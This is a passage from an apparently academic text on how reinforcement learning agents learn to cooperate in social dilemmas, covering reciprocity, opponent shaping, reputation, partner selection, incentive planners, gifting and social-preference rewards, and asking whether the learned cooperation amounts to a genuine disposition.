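Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and one of them plays grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the co-player defects and then defects for ever. Game theorists usually write the discount factor as δ instead of γ, and it can also stand for the probability that another round will follow. A co-player that always cooperates earns

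R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A co-player that defects gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), so the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperating earns 30 and defecting earns 14. At δ = 0.3, cooperating earns about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4.

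Above the threshold, two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium even if neither cares how the other fares. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever the value of δ, so learners may not find cooperation even when it could last.

Repetition stops sustaining cooperation when the players know which round is the last. If both know that round 100 is the last, nothing they do in it can affect later play, so both defect. Their choices in round 99 then can't affect round 100, so they defect there as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A game with a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round avoids the problem, because the players never know that a round is the last.

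The backward argument needs players that can tell which round it is and reason from the end. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on games of exactly 100 rounds, and the agents still cooperated. The researchers chose that length because they expected their small networks to treat it much like an endless game. The agents may have been unable to make use of the fixed end. If so, their cooperation is not evidence of commitment, because they were acting as if later rounds could still reward it. A proper test would include the number of remaining rounds in each agent's observations.

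Agents that learn by trial and error may also fail to reach an equilibrium that a calculating player would choose. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, proved that a set of policies is stable under two common learning methods, Q-learning and actor–critic learning, if every action it prescribes earns strictly more in the long run than the alternatives. In their donation game, cooperating costs an agent c and gives its co-player b. Grim trigger is stable when γ > c/b, which is the threshold derived above applied to this game, although it can break down when agents explore. Win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same choice last time and defects otherwise, is stable when γ > c/(b − c). With b = 5 and c = 1, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.25.

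In simulations with γ = 0.999, agents that began by always defecting moved to win-stay, lose-shift. Under this strategy, an accidental defection leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again, whereas under grim trigger the same mistake ends cooperation for good.

Tit-for-tat is not stable in this sense. After a single slip, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other, and either would do better to cooperate regardless, provided γ > c/b. Learners facing tit-for-tat therefore drift towards unconditional cooperation, which leaves them open to exploitation. When Geng and colleagues let agents choose among whole strategies, the population moved from always defecting to tit-for-tat, then to a more forgiving version of it. It then cycled between forgiving tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and a strategy that does the opposite of the co-player's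 last move, with cooperation close to 100 per cent throughout the cycling.

Agents in one-shot games should always defect, because there are no later rounds in which cooperation could be returned. Yet Geng and colleagues found that two Q-learners can settle into mostly cooperating in these games if they explore little and start with high enough estimates of the rewards for their actions. Defection still earns more, but the learners try it too rarely to correct their estimates. With b = 2 and c = 1, this false equilibrium disappears once agents act at random more than about 29 per cent of the time. An experimenter might well mistake this cooperation for a disposition, since the agents have nothing to gain from it.

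This does not conflict with Leibo and colleagues' finding that patient agents defected more readily in Gathering, since such agents favour whatever is rewarded later.

### Co-players that can retaliate

In a game like Cleanup, no single move counts as defecting, so a tit-for-tat player has nothing obvious to copy. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) solves this by judging a co-player's moves by what the co-player gains from them. Its agent, amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat), first trains two pairs of policies by playing against itself. One pair learns to cooperate because it is trained on the sum of both players' rewards, while the other learns to be selfish because each player is trained on its own reward.

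amTFT starts each game with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner makes a different move from the one this policy would have made in the partner's position, amTFT simulates the game forward from both moves and records the difference in the partner's expected reward as a debit. When the total debit passes a threshold, amTFT switches to the selfish policy for k turns, where k is large enough that the partner loses more than it gained. Then amTFT cooperates again.

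Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in Coins, a game on a 5 × 5 board in which picking up any coin earns a player 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour also makes that player lose 2. Two selfish agents grabbed every coin they could and scored 2 each on average, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 63 for two amTFT agents. Always cooperating instead of always grabbing earned amTFT's partner 33 more points, but earned an unconditional cooperator's partner 41 fewer. A version of amTFT that defected for ever after the first unexpected move scored only 2 against itself, because it treated harmless differences in play as defection.

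The researchers trained a new agent, only on its own reward, to play Coins against a fixed teacher. The agent learned to cooperate when the teacher was amTFT, which retaliates, and to take the teacher's coins when the teacher cooperated unconditionally. That result is clear, but it covers only one game, because the researchers could not get the same retraining to run stably in a modified version of the video game Pong. Only the learner is a self-interested cooperator here, since the cooperative half of amTFT learned from its partner's rewards as well as its own.

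Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, built a reciprocator that never sees its partner's rewards. It learns to predict how the partner will respond to each of its own actions, and then estimates the partner's gain by putting itself in the partner's position. If Q(s, a, b) is the value to the agent of doing a while the partner does b in state s, and b̂(a) is the predicted response to a, the agent's cooperative policy maximises

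Q(s, a, b) + α · Q(s, b̂(a), a)

where α is a weight that the designer sets. The added term is the agent's own value function with the roles swapped. A second policy subtracts a term of this kind, and so tries to harm the partner. The agent keeps a running total of how far the partner's moves fall short of what a cooperator's would have been worth to it, and switches to the harmful policy for a fixed number of steps when the total gets too high.

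The tests again compared partners that could and couldn't retaliate, here against a PPO learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. When the reciprocator used only its cooperative policy, the PPO agent exploited it and earned 3.7 per round to the reciprocator's 0.7. When the reciprocator could switch policies, the two earned a combined 5.99 per round out of a possible 6, whether or not it was still learning. Two PPO agents playing each other had earned a combined 2.

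Retaliation had less effect in a two-player miniature of Cleanup. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps over training, compared with 31,000 for the purely cooperative version. Total reward was 16 with the switching agent, 18 with the cooperative one and 14 with two PPO agents, but these differences are within the spread between runs. A zapped partner can't clean, and Morri and colleagues suggest that punishment helps little when the main difficulty is dividing up the work.

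### Learners that anticipate other learners

A reciprocator influences its partner's learning without modelling it. Other methods build that influence into the agent's own training. An ordinary learner changes its weights θ₁ to increase its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the co-player's weights θ₂ as given. LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead increases

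V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂(θ₁))

where Δθ₂ is the learning step that the co-player is about to take, which depends on how the first agent plays. The agent can then prefer actions that teach its co-player to cooperate. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

LOLA has to assume a learning rule for its co-player, and Weis and colleagues point out that this assumption is inconsistent if the co-player also uses LOLA. Other methods, including the learning-aware policy gradients of Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, do not need to assume a learning rule. They extend the agent's time horizon over many of the co-player's updates, so the agent can learn through ordinary reinforcement learning how its current play changes the co-player later. But they need some agents to learn fast and others slowly.

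Meulemans and colleagues explain why shaping leads to cooperation. The best policy against a naive learner is extortion, which means playing so that the learner earns more by cooperating while the extortioner takes the larger share. When two extortioners meet, each pushes the other to cooperate until both do. A population needs both kinds of agent, because agents have reason to learn extortion only if there are naive learners to exploit, and mutual cooperation emerges when extortioners play each other.

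Weis and colleagues reproduced this without separate fast and slow learners. Their agents read the whole history of an episode before each move, so they can adapt to a co-player during the episode even with fixed weights (in-context learning). Each agent played half its episodes against another learner and half against simple players, whose probabilities of cooperating on the opening move and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round were drawn at random. No agent could see which kind of co-player it had. The learners converged on cooperation under two training methods, in ten runs of each.

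Weis and colleagues then removed the variety of co-players, and in a separate experiment told each agent at the start whom it was facing. Both changes led to mutual defection. An agent that already knows its co-player has no need to adapt during the episode, so its co-player can't shape its behaviour. To check this explanation, they froze an agent that had learned to adapt to the simple players and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. When two such extortioners were trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation.

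The cooperation here arises from self-interest, since each agent optimises only for a larger share. The shaping also depends on the co-player being able to adapt, so it should fail against one with a fixed policy.

### Reputation, and what anonymity removes

Reputation lets an agent's conduct towards one co-player affect how others treat it. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, compared agents and people in Cleanup, in groups of five. They gave each agent an intrinsic reward on top of its apples:

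−α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. The weight α was between 2.4 and 3.0, and β between 0.16 and 0.20, so an agent's penalty for cleaning less than the others was roughly fifteen times its penalty for cleaning more. Agents could track who had cleaned in the identifiable condition, but could hardly tell one another apart in the anonymous condition.

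The researchers trained 120 agents for each condition. Identifiable groups cleaned more, ate more apples and took turns at the river more often, and all these differences were highly significant. The 120 human participants showed the same pattern. Among both agents and humans, groups that took turns more also tended to harvest more.

The agents' result is weak evidence about whether concern for reputation had become a disposition, because McKee and colleagues wrote that concern into the reward, and it could work without co-players rewarding a good reputation. They also trained different agents for the two conditions, so no agent learned to cooperate while identifiable and then became anonymous. The human groups each played seven episodes under both conditions, and half of them started with the identifiable one. People cleaned less when they were anonymous, which suggests that much of their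 cleaning had depended on being identifiable. However, the comparison averages over both orders, so it doesn't show whether groups that started out identifiable kept up some of their cleaning. Anonymity may also have weakened punishment, because players could give up 4 points to fine another player 40, and a habitual free rider is hard to single out when everyone looks alike.

In Chiva Gil (2026), *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reputation is only public information, and agents can ignore it if they like. In each round, 500 Q-learners meet random partners for a single Prisoner's Dilemma, seeing their own reputation and their partner's. A social norm then gives each player a new reputation, depending on what it did and to whom. Only some norms led to cooperation:

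| Norm | Defects against a bad partner | Defects against a good partner | Cooperates with a bad partner | Cooperates with a good partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Image Scoring | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Defection |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good | Defection |
| All Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |

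Under both norms that worked, an agent keeps its good reputation when it refuses to help a bad partner. The All Bad norm tests the effect of anonymity by giving every agent the same reputation whatever it does. Reputation then carries no information, and cooperation collapses. Even under a good norm, cooperation spreads quickly only after enough agents have started treating good and bad partners differently.

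Geng and colleagues did get cooperation from Image Scoring, but their simulated agents always defected against bad partners and had to learn only how to treat good ones. The agents therefore never had to discover that punishing bad partners increases their own reward. The condition for cooperation in this setting is γq > c/b, where q is the probability of seeing a partner's reputation. With b = 5 and c = 1, agents that see fewer than one reputation in five cannot sustain cooperation, however high the discount factor γ is.

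### Choosing partners, and having neighbours

An agent that can choose its partners can punish defectors by avoiding them, without reducing its own payoff. In Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Q-learners see every other agent's latest action, choose a partner, and play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with it. The chosen agent can't refuse. Agents get no reward for selection itself, so they learn whom to choose only from the game's payoffs, which are T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

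The agents first learned to defect, because they chose partners without regard to past behaviour, so a good record brought no extra games. After about 2,500 episodes they had learned to find cooperators, mainly to exploit them. But cooperators were now getting more games than defectors, and from about episode 5,000 they learned to defect against partners that had exploited others. That made exploitation less rewarding, and after about 15,000 episodes most encounters were cooperative and most agents played something like tit-for-tat. With more random exploration, groups passed through these phases faster but cooperated less in the end, and with too little they had trouble reaching cooperation at all.

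Anastassacos and colleagues also ran the simulation with random pairing. Those agents learned to defect and never learned to cooperate. As in Coins, the experiment removed the condition being tested from the start of training, so it shows that partner choice was needed for cooperation to arise. It doesn't show how agents that already cooperated would have behaved once they could no longer choose partners.

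Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, studied agents that can play only their neighbours in a network. They placed 32 Q-learners on 100 random networks of each of three types and paired neighbours at random. Mutual defection spread in dense networks. In one type, most runs ended in complete defection when the chance of a link between any two agents was above 0.2. In another type, every network had the same number of links, but the average number of steps between agents varied. Mutual defection stayed below 60 per cent of encounters when that average was above 3.5, and could exceed 90 per cent when it was under 3.

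Son and colleagues explain the effect of density through the discount factor, δ. An agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same kind of opponent twice in a row, so the future consequences of its choice count for less, as if δ were lower. With their payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player yields a lower return than defecting when δ falls below 0.2. Separation matters because it slows the spread of defection from neighbour to neighbour.

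They also returned to partner choice and found that knowing a partner's identity can reduce cooperation. When agents saw only a partner's last action, adding its identity brought mutual cooperation below 30 per cent of encounters. A defector needs to learn about only one victim, whereas a popular cooperator must learn to resist each exploiter separately. When agents saw five or ten past actions, mutual cooperation rose above 50 per cent, and the effect of identity was no longer statistically clear.

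This is compatible with the finding of McKee and colleagues that groups did better when members could recognise each other, because being identifiable in Cleanup meant that others could see an agent's record of cleaning. In the experiments of Son and colleagues and of Weis and colleagues, names mainly allowed agents to treat particular co-players differently. Self-interested agents seem to cooperate when others know about their past behaviour, rather than just their identity.

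### A disposition, or only a strategy?

An agent that learned tit-for-tat in one of these populations has arguably acquired a disposition. After training, it will cooperate with any partner that has just cooperated, and on the simple analysis of dispositions, that is all a disposition to reciprocate requires. Its cooperation can be conditional and still count as a disposition, just as a glass is fragile even though it breaks only when struck. The agents that Anastassacos and colleagues trained also chose their moves from the partner's last action alone. With its weights frozen, such an agent would therefore reciprocate cooperation even in its final round, as a person who had internalised reciprocity would.

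The person, though, would know that it was the last round, while nothing in the agent's observations distinguishes that round from any other, so the agent fails the persistence condition. If it is a Q-learner, its out-of-date value estimates arguably count as expecting a payoff too.

People who think the agent has only a strategy can also point out that, in Coins and in the tests by Morri and colleagues, the same kind of learner that cooperated with a retaliator exploited a partner that never retaliated. I don't think this settles the question, because the evidence concerns what a learning algorithm produces under different conditions. A policy that has finished learning might still behave decently towards a new partner.

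The in-context learners that Weis and colleagues trained are a harder case for anyone who argues that agents have cooperative dispositions, because they adapt to a partner without any change in their weights. They infer what kind of co-player they have and move towards the reply that earns the most reward, which is to defect if the partner cooperates whatever happens. Freezing the weights therefore doesn't preserve their cooperation, which depends on how the partner will respond to defection.

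An agent trained among tit-for-tat players can learn to cooperate unconditionally, but only because every partner it meets retaliates against defection. If its policy were then frozen, it would keep helping a partner that could never repay or punish it. It would look more principled than any agent that reciprocates, though it may just be unable to tell that the new partner can't retaliate.

An experimenter could supply that information by marking the co-players that cannot retaliate, but the agent would have to learn what the mark means. If it learns by playing marked co-players for its own reward, it will also learn that exploiting them increases that reward. The experience needed to make the test fair would then also train the agent to fail it. If an agent could understand the mark some other way, for instance from a description, its behaviour towards a marked co-player would be much better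 evidence.

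## Rewards given by others, and what happens when they stop

In the experiments on retaliation and partner choice, the agents without an incentive had never had one, so they had no cooperation to lose. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, tested whether cooperation lasts after the incentive is removed. They used extra rewards and penalties to get agents to cooperate, then removed both and let the agents keep learning. The cooperation lasted in some games but not in others.

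### A planner that pays and fines

Two learners play one round of a game in each episode. Each learner's policy is a single adjustable number, θ, and the learner cooperates with probability e^θ / (1 + e^θ). It observes and remembers nothing, so it can't reciprocate or detect whether anyone is rewarding it. A third agent, the planner, sees what both learners did and raises or lowers each one's payoff by up to 3 points as a reward or penalty.

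At each update, player i changes its θ to increase its total expected reward:

Δθᵢ = ηᵢ (∇ᵢVᵢ + ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)

Here Vᵢ is the player's expected reward from the game, Vᵢᵖ is its expected reward from the planner, ηᵢ is its learning step size, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to θᵢ. The planner's reward is added to the game's reward.

The planner tries to maximise V, the sum of the players' payoffs from the game. Ordinary reinforcement learning works badly for this, because payments don't count towards V and can only affect it later, by changing what the players learn. The planner therefore looks one learning step ahead and evaluates V at the weights the players are about to have. To a first approximation, its own update is

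Δθₚ = ηₚ Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV

The term in brackets is how a change in the planner's policy would alter player i's next learning step, and ∇ᵢV is how that step would alter the total payoff. The planner increases a reward when their product is positive. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 point and gives its partner 3, so under this rule the planner always moves towards rewarding cooperation. The full version also penalises the planner slightly for the rewards and fines it hands out. Baumann and colleagues took the idea of looking ahead from LOLA, whose agents use it for their own benefit.

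In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner began by rewarding cooperation. Once the players almost always cooperated, penalising defection took less intervention than rewarding cooperation, because defection was rare. The planner stopped rewarding mutual cooperation, and the amounts it handed out fell towards zero.

Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off after 4,000 episodes and ran another 4,000 without it. In all three games, each player received 3 for mutual cooperation (R) and 1 for mutual defection (P), and began with a 25 per cent chance of cooperating. The percentages are rates of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs.

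| Game | T | S | Without a planner | With the planner | 4,000 episodes after switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 0 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.5 | 2 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 0 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

### Why cooperation outlasted the planner in Stag Hunt

The payoffs explain all three results. If a player's partner cooperates with probability q, the player's gain from cooperating instead of defecting is

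q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is −1 whatever the partner does. In Chicken it is 1 − 1.5q, which is negative when q is above two-thirds. In Stag Hunt it is 2q − 1, which is positive when q is above one-half.

When the planner was removed, every player was cooperating more than 99 per cent of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could gain a point by defecting, and they learned to do so. In Chicken, each could gain about half a point by defecting, but only until its partner began to defect too. After that, the player did better if it kept cooperating. The average total payoff that Baumann and colleagues report for Chicken implies that one player cooperated and the other defected in about 45 per cent of rounds, and that both defected in only about 1 per cent. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium of Chicken, so it was probably still falling at the end,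 though results differed widely between runs.

In Stag Hunt, a player facing a reliable cooperator loses a point by defecting, so further learning strengthened cooperation slightly. Players that started without a planner had learned to defect under the same payoffs, because a partner that cooperates only a quarter of the time is too unreliable to hunt with. The planner only had to get both players cooperating more than half the time, after which cooperation was a self-enforcing equilibrium.

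Cooperation that continues after the rewards stop is therefore not enough to show that agents have internalised anything. The Stag Hunt players meet the persistence condition only in the weak sense that their behaviour continued, since they had no way to notice that the payments had ended. They fail the condition of no expected payoff outright, because even without the planner, cooperation earned them 3 points and defection would have earned them 2. Withdrawing the rewards is an informative test only in a game that favours defection once they are gone. The Prisoner's Dilemma clearly does, and cooperation there did not last.

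That collapse has limits as evidence. It happened only because the players kept learning. If their policies had been frozen, they would have kept cooperating about 99 per cent of the time. Each player also stored only one number, its current tendency to cooperate, so it could not have had a separate motive.

The decline was also gradual. With these payoffs, the total payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 2 + 2(p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the players' chances of cooperating. The reported average of 2.60 after switch-off therefore implies that players still cooperated about 15 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.6 per cent for players that never had a planner. One cause is the learning rule. The size of each update is proportional to p(1 − p), so an agent that cooperates 99.4 per cent of the time initially unlearns about forty times more slowly than one that cooperates half the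 time. A test soon after the switch-off would therefore have found cooperation almost intact.

No result as clear as this exists for a richer game. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) tested the planner on a version of Coins. Learning took more than 100,000 episodes and produced only partial cooperation, which varied widely across five runs. In one run, a player ended up worse off than if both had grabbed every coin. With so little cooperation, switching the planner off would not have revealed much.

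### Agents that pay each other

Someone has to install a central planner. Researchers have also let agents reward each other, which raises the question of whether the agents keep giving rewards once everyone cooperates.

In Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, each agent has a policy, which chooses its actions, and a separate incentive function, which observes what the others do and decides how much to reward them. Training repeats four steps:

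1. The agents play an episode, and each receives its own reward from the game plus whatever the others give it.
2. Each agent updates its policy to increase that total.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function according to whether its earlier payments led the others to behave in ways that raised its own reward from the game, minus a cost for paying.

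The separate function matters because a reward takes effect only after the recipient has learned from it. When Yang and colleagues instead let an ordinary learner give rewards as one of its actions, some runs succeeded and others failed, because the giver seldom benefited within the same episode.

Their simplest test is Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point, before the other can leave through a door and gain 10. Ordinary learners either stayed where they were or went to the locked door. Agents that could learn to reward each other came close to the best possible total of 9, with one rewarding the other for pulling the lever. Late in training, the agent at the lever was still receiving rewards from its partner, while the agent at the door received almost none. Without those rewards, pulling the lever only loses a point, so an agent that kept learning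 would have every reason to stop.

In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent came to do most of the cleaning, while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner until the end of training. These rewards took almost nothing from the giver, because Yang and colleagues multiplied the cost of giving by 0.0001 in this game. The cleaning was less steady than one would guess from the final harvest. Around episode 30,000 in one set-up, an agent that had cleaned consistently stopped for a while. Yang and colleagues explain that agents keep exploring, and that one may change its behaviour if it happens to be rewarded for the wrong action.

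The agents that gave rewards did not need to value their partners' welfare. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against an ordinary learner, the reward-giving agent learned to reward its partner for cooperating while it defected. The players reached mutual cooperation only when both could give rewards.

### Payments that stop while the threat remains

Cooperation sustained by learned payments is also easily disrupted. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows that cooperation among Yang's agents can break down when the game's payoffs are multiplied by a constant, although the dilemma stays the same. A payment that outweighed the temptation to defect may be too small once that temptation has grown. MATE, a rival method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, has the same weakness, and its agents keep exchanging tokens even when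 everyone cooperates. In both cases cooperation depended on the balance between payment and temptation, as one would expect if the agents were cooperating for the payment.

Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, scales the incentive to the game's rewards. When an agent's latest step goes at least as well as it predicted, it tells its neighbours what reward it received. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference, and both then adjust the rewards they learn from. Suppose one player repeatedly exploits another in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the exploiter gets T and the victim averages S. The difference is S − T. Adding it to the exploiter's reward gives T + (S − T) = S, and subtracting it from the victim's gives S − (S − T) = T, so the two payoffs are swapped.

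A player facing a cooperator now gets R for cooperating and S for defecting. Facing a defector, it gets T for cooperating and P for defecting. Cooperation is better either way, and multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change this. In experiments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins and Harvest, Altmann and colleagues made the rewards grow, shrink or fluctuate during training. Cooperation under DRIVE dipped when the rewards came close to zero but soon recovered, while the other payment methods lost cooperation in most settings.

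When everyone cooperates equally, the differences are zero and no one pays anything, but this doesn't show that the agents no longer need an incentive. The penalty for defecting is still in force, and it goes unused because it deters defection. Similarly, just before the switch-off, Baumann's planner was handing out almost nothing, yet the Prisoner's Dilemma players depended on it completely. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that mutual defection would again be a possible equilibrium if all the agents stopped following the exchange protocol. Whether an incentive has ended therefore depends on what would happen to a defector, since payments can stop long before the incentive does.

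### Gifts that disappear

Gifting is the only one of these forms of reward that ends by itself. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021), an agent chooses a move and, at the same time, whether to give away a fixed amount of its own reward. The recipient gets the full amount.

Their main game is a Stag Hunt in which two players who hunt together get 2 each, a forager always gets 1, and a lone hunter gets r, a negative number. Hunting is the better choice when 2q + r(1 − q) > 1, or

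q > (1 − r) / (2 − r)

With r = −2, a player should hunt only if its partner hunts more than 75 per cent of the time. The threshold rises to 87.5 per cent with r = −6 and about 92 per cent with r = −10. Each equilibrium has a basin of attraction, the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it. Joint hunting has a small basin when the penalty for hunting alone is large, so agents with random starting policies usually end up foraging.

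Wang and colleagues calculated that gifts enlarge the basin of attraction for joint hunting, and that bigger gifts enlarge it more. They then trained Q-learners 1,024 times in each setting, with gifts of 10. At r = −10, joint hunting emerged in 19.0 per cent of runs with gifting and in none without it. At r = −6, gifting raised the share from 8.6 to 21.4 per cent. At r = −2, the share was slightly lower with gifting, 22.0 per cent compared with 25.4, perhaps because the extra actions made exploration harder. In groups of three and four, gifting raised the share by only a few percentage points.

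They describe gifts as reducing the risk of hunting, but their equations suggest that gifts work by changing how the giver learns. The recipient gets the gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift can't make hunting the better choice. An agent that often gives has a low average reward, so both hunting and foraging without giving look better than average, and the update strengthens whichever the agent already does more often. With r = −6, two agents that each hunt 60 per cent of the time would normally drift towards foraging, since 60 per cent is well below the 87.5 per cent threshold, but enough gifting can tip them towards hunting. This explanation fits the calculated basins. The Q-learners follow a different rule, so gifts may have helped them for some other reason.

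Whatever the mechanism, the gifts don't last. In a one-shot game, an agent always earns more by making the same move and keeping its reward, so no equilibrium includes a gift. Wang and colleagues trained a pair of agents that began with a strong tendency to give. The pair gave less and less during training, and ended up hunting together without any gifts. The agents themselves had withdrawn the incentive, and cooperation survived for the same reason that it survived the loss of Baumann's planner in Stag Hunt. In repeated games, though, an agent may learn to cooperate only while gifts keep coming.

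### What people do when a fine or reward ends

Studies of people have found a pattern that appears in none of these agents. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied parents who collected their children late from day care, which forced a teacher to stay on. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary, six of ten private centres in Haifa introduced a fine and later removed it, while the other four served as controls. According to a 1998 draft by Gneezy and Rustichini, they counted late parents for four weeks without a fine, and the fine then applied for twelve. The number of late parents rose significantly under the fine and did not fall again when it ended.

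It is odd that a fine made parents later, but their behaviour after it was removed matters more here. If they had only been weighing costs, removing the fine should have returned their lateness to its original level or, if the fine had somehow been encouraging lateness, reduced it. On the popular reading, the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy, and this crowded out an earlier reason to be punctual. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, describes this reading as intuitively powerful. Crowding out means that a payment or penalty weakens a motive that was already there.

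Gneezy and Rustichini give more weight to information in their own explanation. The agreement between parents and a day-care centre doesn't spell out what happens to people who are late, and parents may learn something about that from a fine. A parent who had feared an angry teacher, or the loss of the child's place, might conclude that lateness is a minor matter, and would still think so after the fine was removed. On this account, parents could have kept arriving late without any change in their regard for the teacher, so their continued lateness doesn't prove a change of values, just as continued cooperation doesn't in Stag Hunt. The study is also small, and Metcalf and colleagues revisited it as a candidate for replication.

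Psychologists have much more evidence about rewards, though most of it concerns people's interest in an activity rather than how they treat others. Deci, Koestner and Ryan's *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) combined 128 studies. Its main measure was free-choice motivation, which typically means how much people continue an activity when nobody is rewarding them and they could do something else. Rewards for taking part reduced it by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. If the scores follow a bell curve, a reduction of 0.40 puts the average rewarded person below about 66 per cent of those who were never rewarded. Self-reported interest fell less, by 0.15 with rewards for taking part and 0.17 with rewards for finishing. Positive feedback raised motivation.

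Researchers still dispute how general the harm is. In a 1994 meta-analysis, Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded that the negative effects were limited and easy to prevent in practice. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called that analysis seriously flawed and its conclusions wrong. Cameron, Banko and Pierce answered with another meta-analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, whose subtitle calls the pervasive harm a myth. The two sides disagree more about how typical the harmful cases are than about whether rewards can ever do harm. Even the 1999 figures vary with the kind of reward, and feedback has the opposite effect, so it seems safer to say that some rewards undermine some people's interest than to state a general law.

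### Extinction without crowding out

In conditioning research, extinction is the fading of a learned behaviour after the reward that maintained it ends. Baumann's players showed this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where their cooperation fell back towards the level of players that had never had a planner. Crowding out would take cooperation below that level. An agent that cooperated half the time before others rewarded it would cooperate less than half the time after those rewards ended, even with plenty of time to settle.

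The simple reward learner has no mechanism for this. Its update adds two separate terms, the gradient from the game, ∇ᵢVᵢ, and the gradient from the payment, ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ. When the payment ends, the second term becomes zero and the first is what it would have been without any payments. From then on, two players with the same θ and the same partner will learn in the same way, even if one of them was once paid.

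Crowding out would require the payment to reduce the weight of another motive for cooperating. Ann, in the earlier common-fund example, gives 0.5 when nobody is watching because her own discomfort at falling short has a weight of A = 1. If a period of fines reduced A to 0.6, she would give only about 0.17 after the fines ended. Baumann's players have no counterpart to A. An agent with a fixed social preference in its reward does have one, but a payment would be added to that term without changing its weight.

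A temporary reward can still leave simple learners permanently worse off if the game has more than one equilibrium. Suppose two players in Baumann's Stag Hunt are hunting together, and a badly designed scheme rewards them for foraging until each hunts less than half the time. When the scheme ends, they will keep foraging. This would look much like the day-care result, since behaviour got worse under the incentive and did not recover, but the players' motives would not have changed. The parents may have been in a similar position, if each was punctual partly because the others were.

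For Gneezy and Rustichini's own explanation to apply to an agent, the agent would have to draw conclusions from the fact that somebody had imposed a fine. Baumann's players receive the fine only as a number in their training signal and can't infer anything from it about the person who set it. An agent that models the people rewarding it, like the learner with a caregiver described in a later section, could at least represent such a conclusion.

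## Concern for others built into the reward function

A social preference built into an agent's reward function stays there until somebody changes the program, whereas rewards from a planner or a partner can stop. Designers have written such preferences in several ways, and the differences affect whom an agent helps and when.

### A weight on the co-player's reward

The simplest social preference adds a fraction of the co-player's reward to the agent's own:

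u₁ = r₁ + w · r₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the agent's and its co-player's rewards from the game, and u₁ is the total reward used to train the agent. If w = 0, the agent is selfish, and if w = 1, it counts both rewards equally. If w is negative, it gains from its co-player's losses.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an agent adds w times its co-player's payoff to its own. Against a cooperator, it gets 3 + 3w for cooperating and 5 for defecting, since the exploited co-player gets nothing. Cooperating is at least as good when w ≥ 2/3. Against a defector, it gets 5w for cooperating and 1 + w for defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when w ≥ 1/4. In general, the threshold is (T − R) / (R − S) against a cooperator and (P − S) / (T − P) against a defector.

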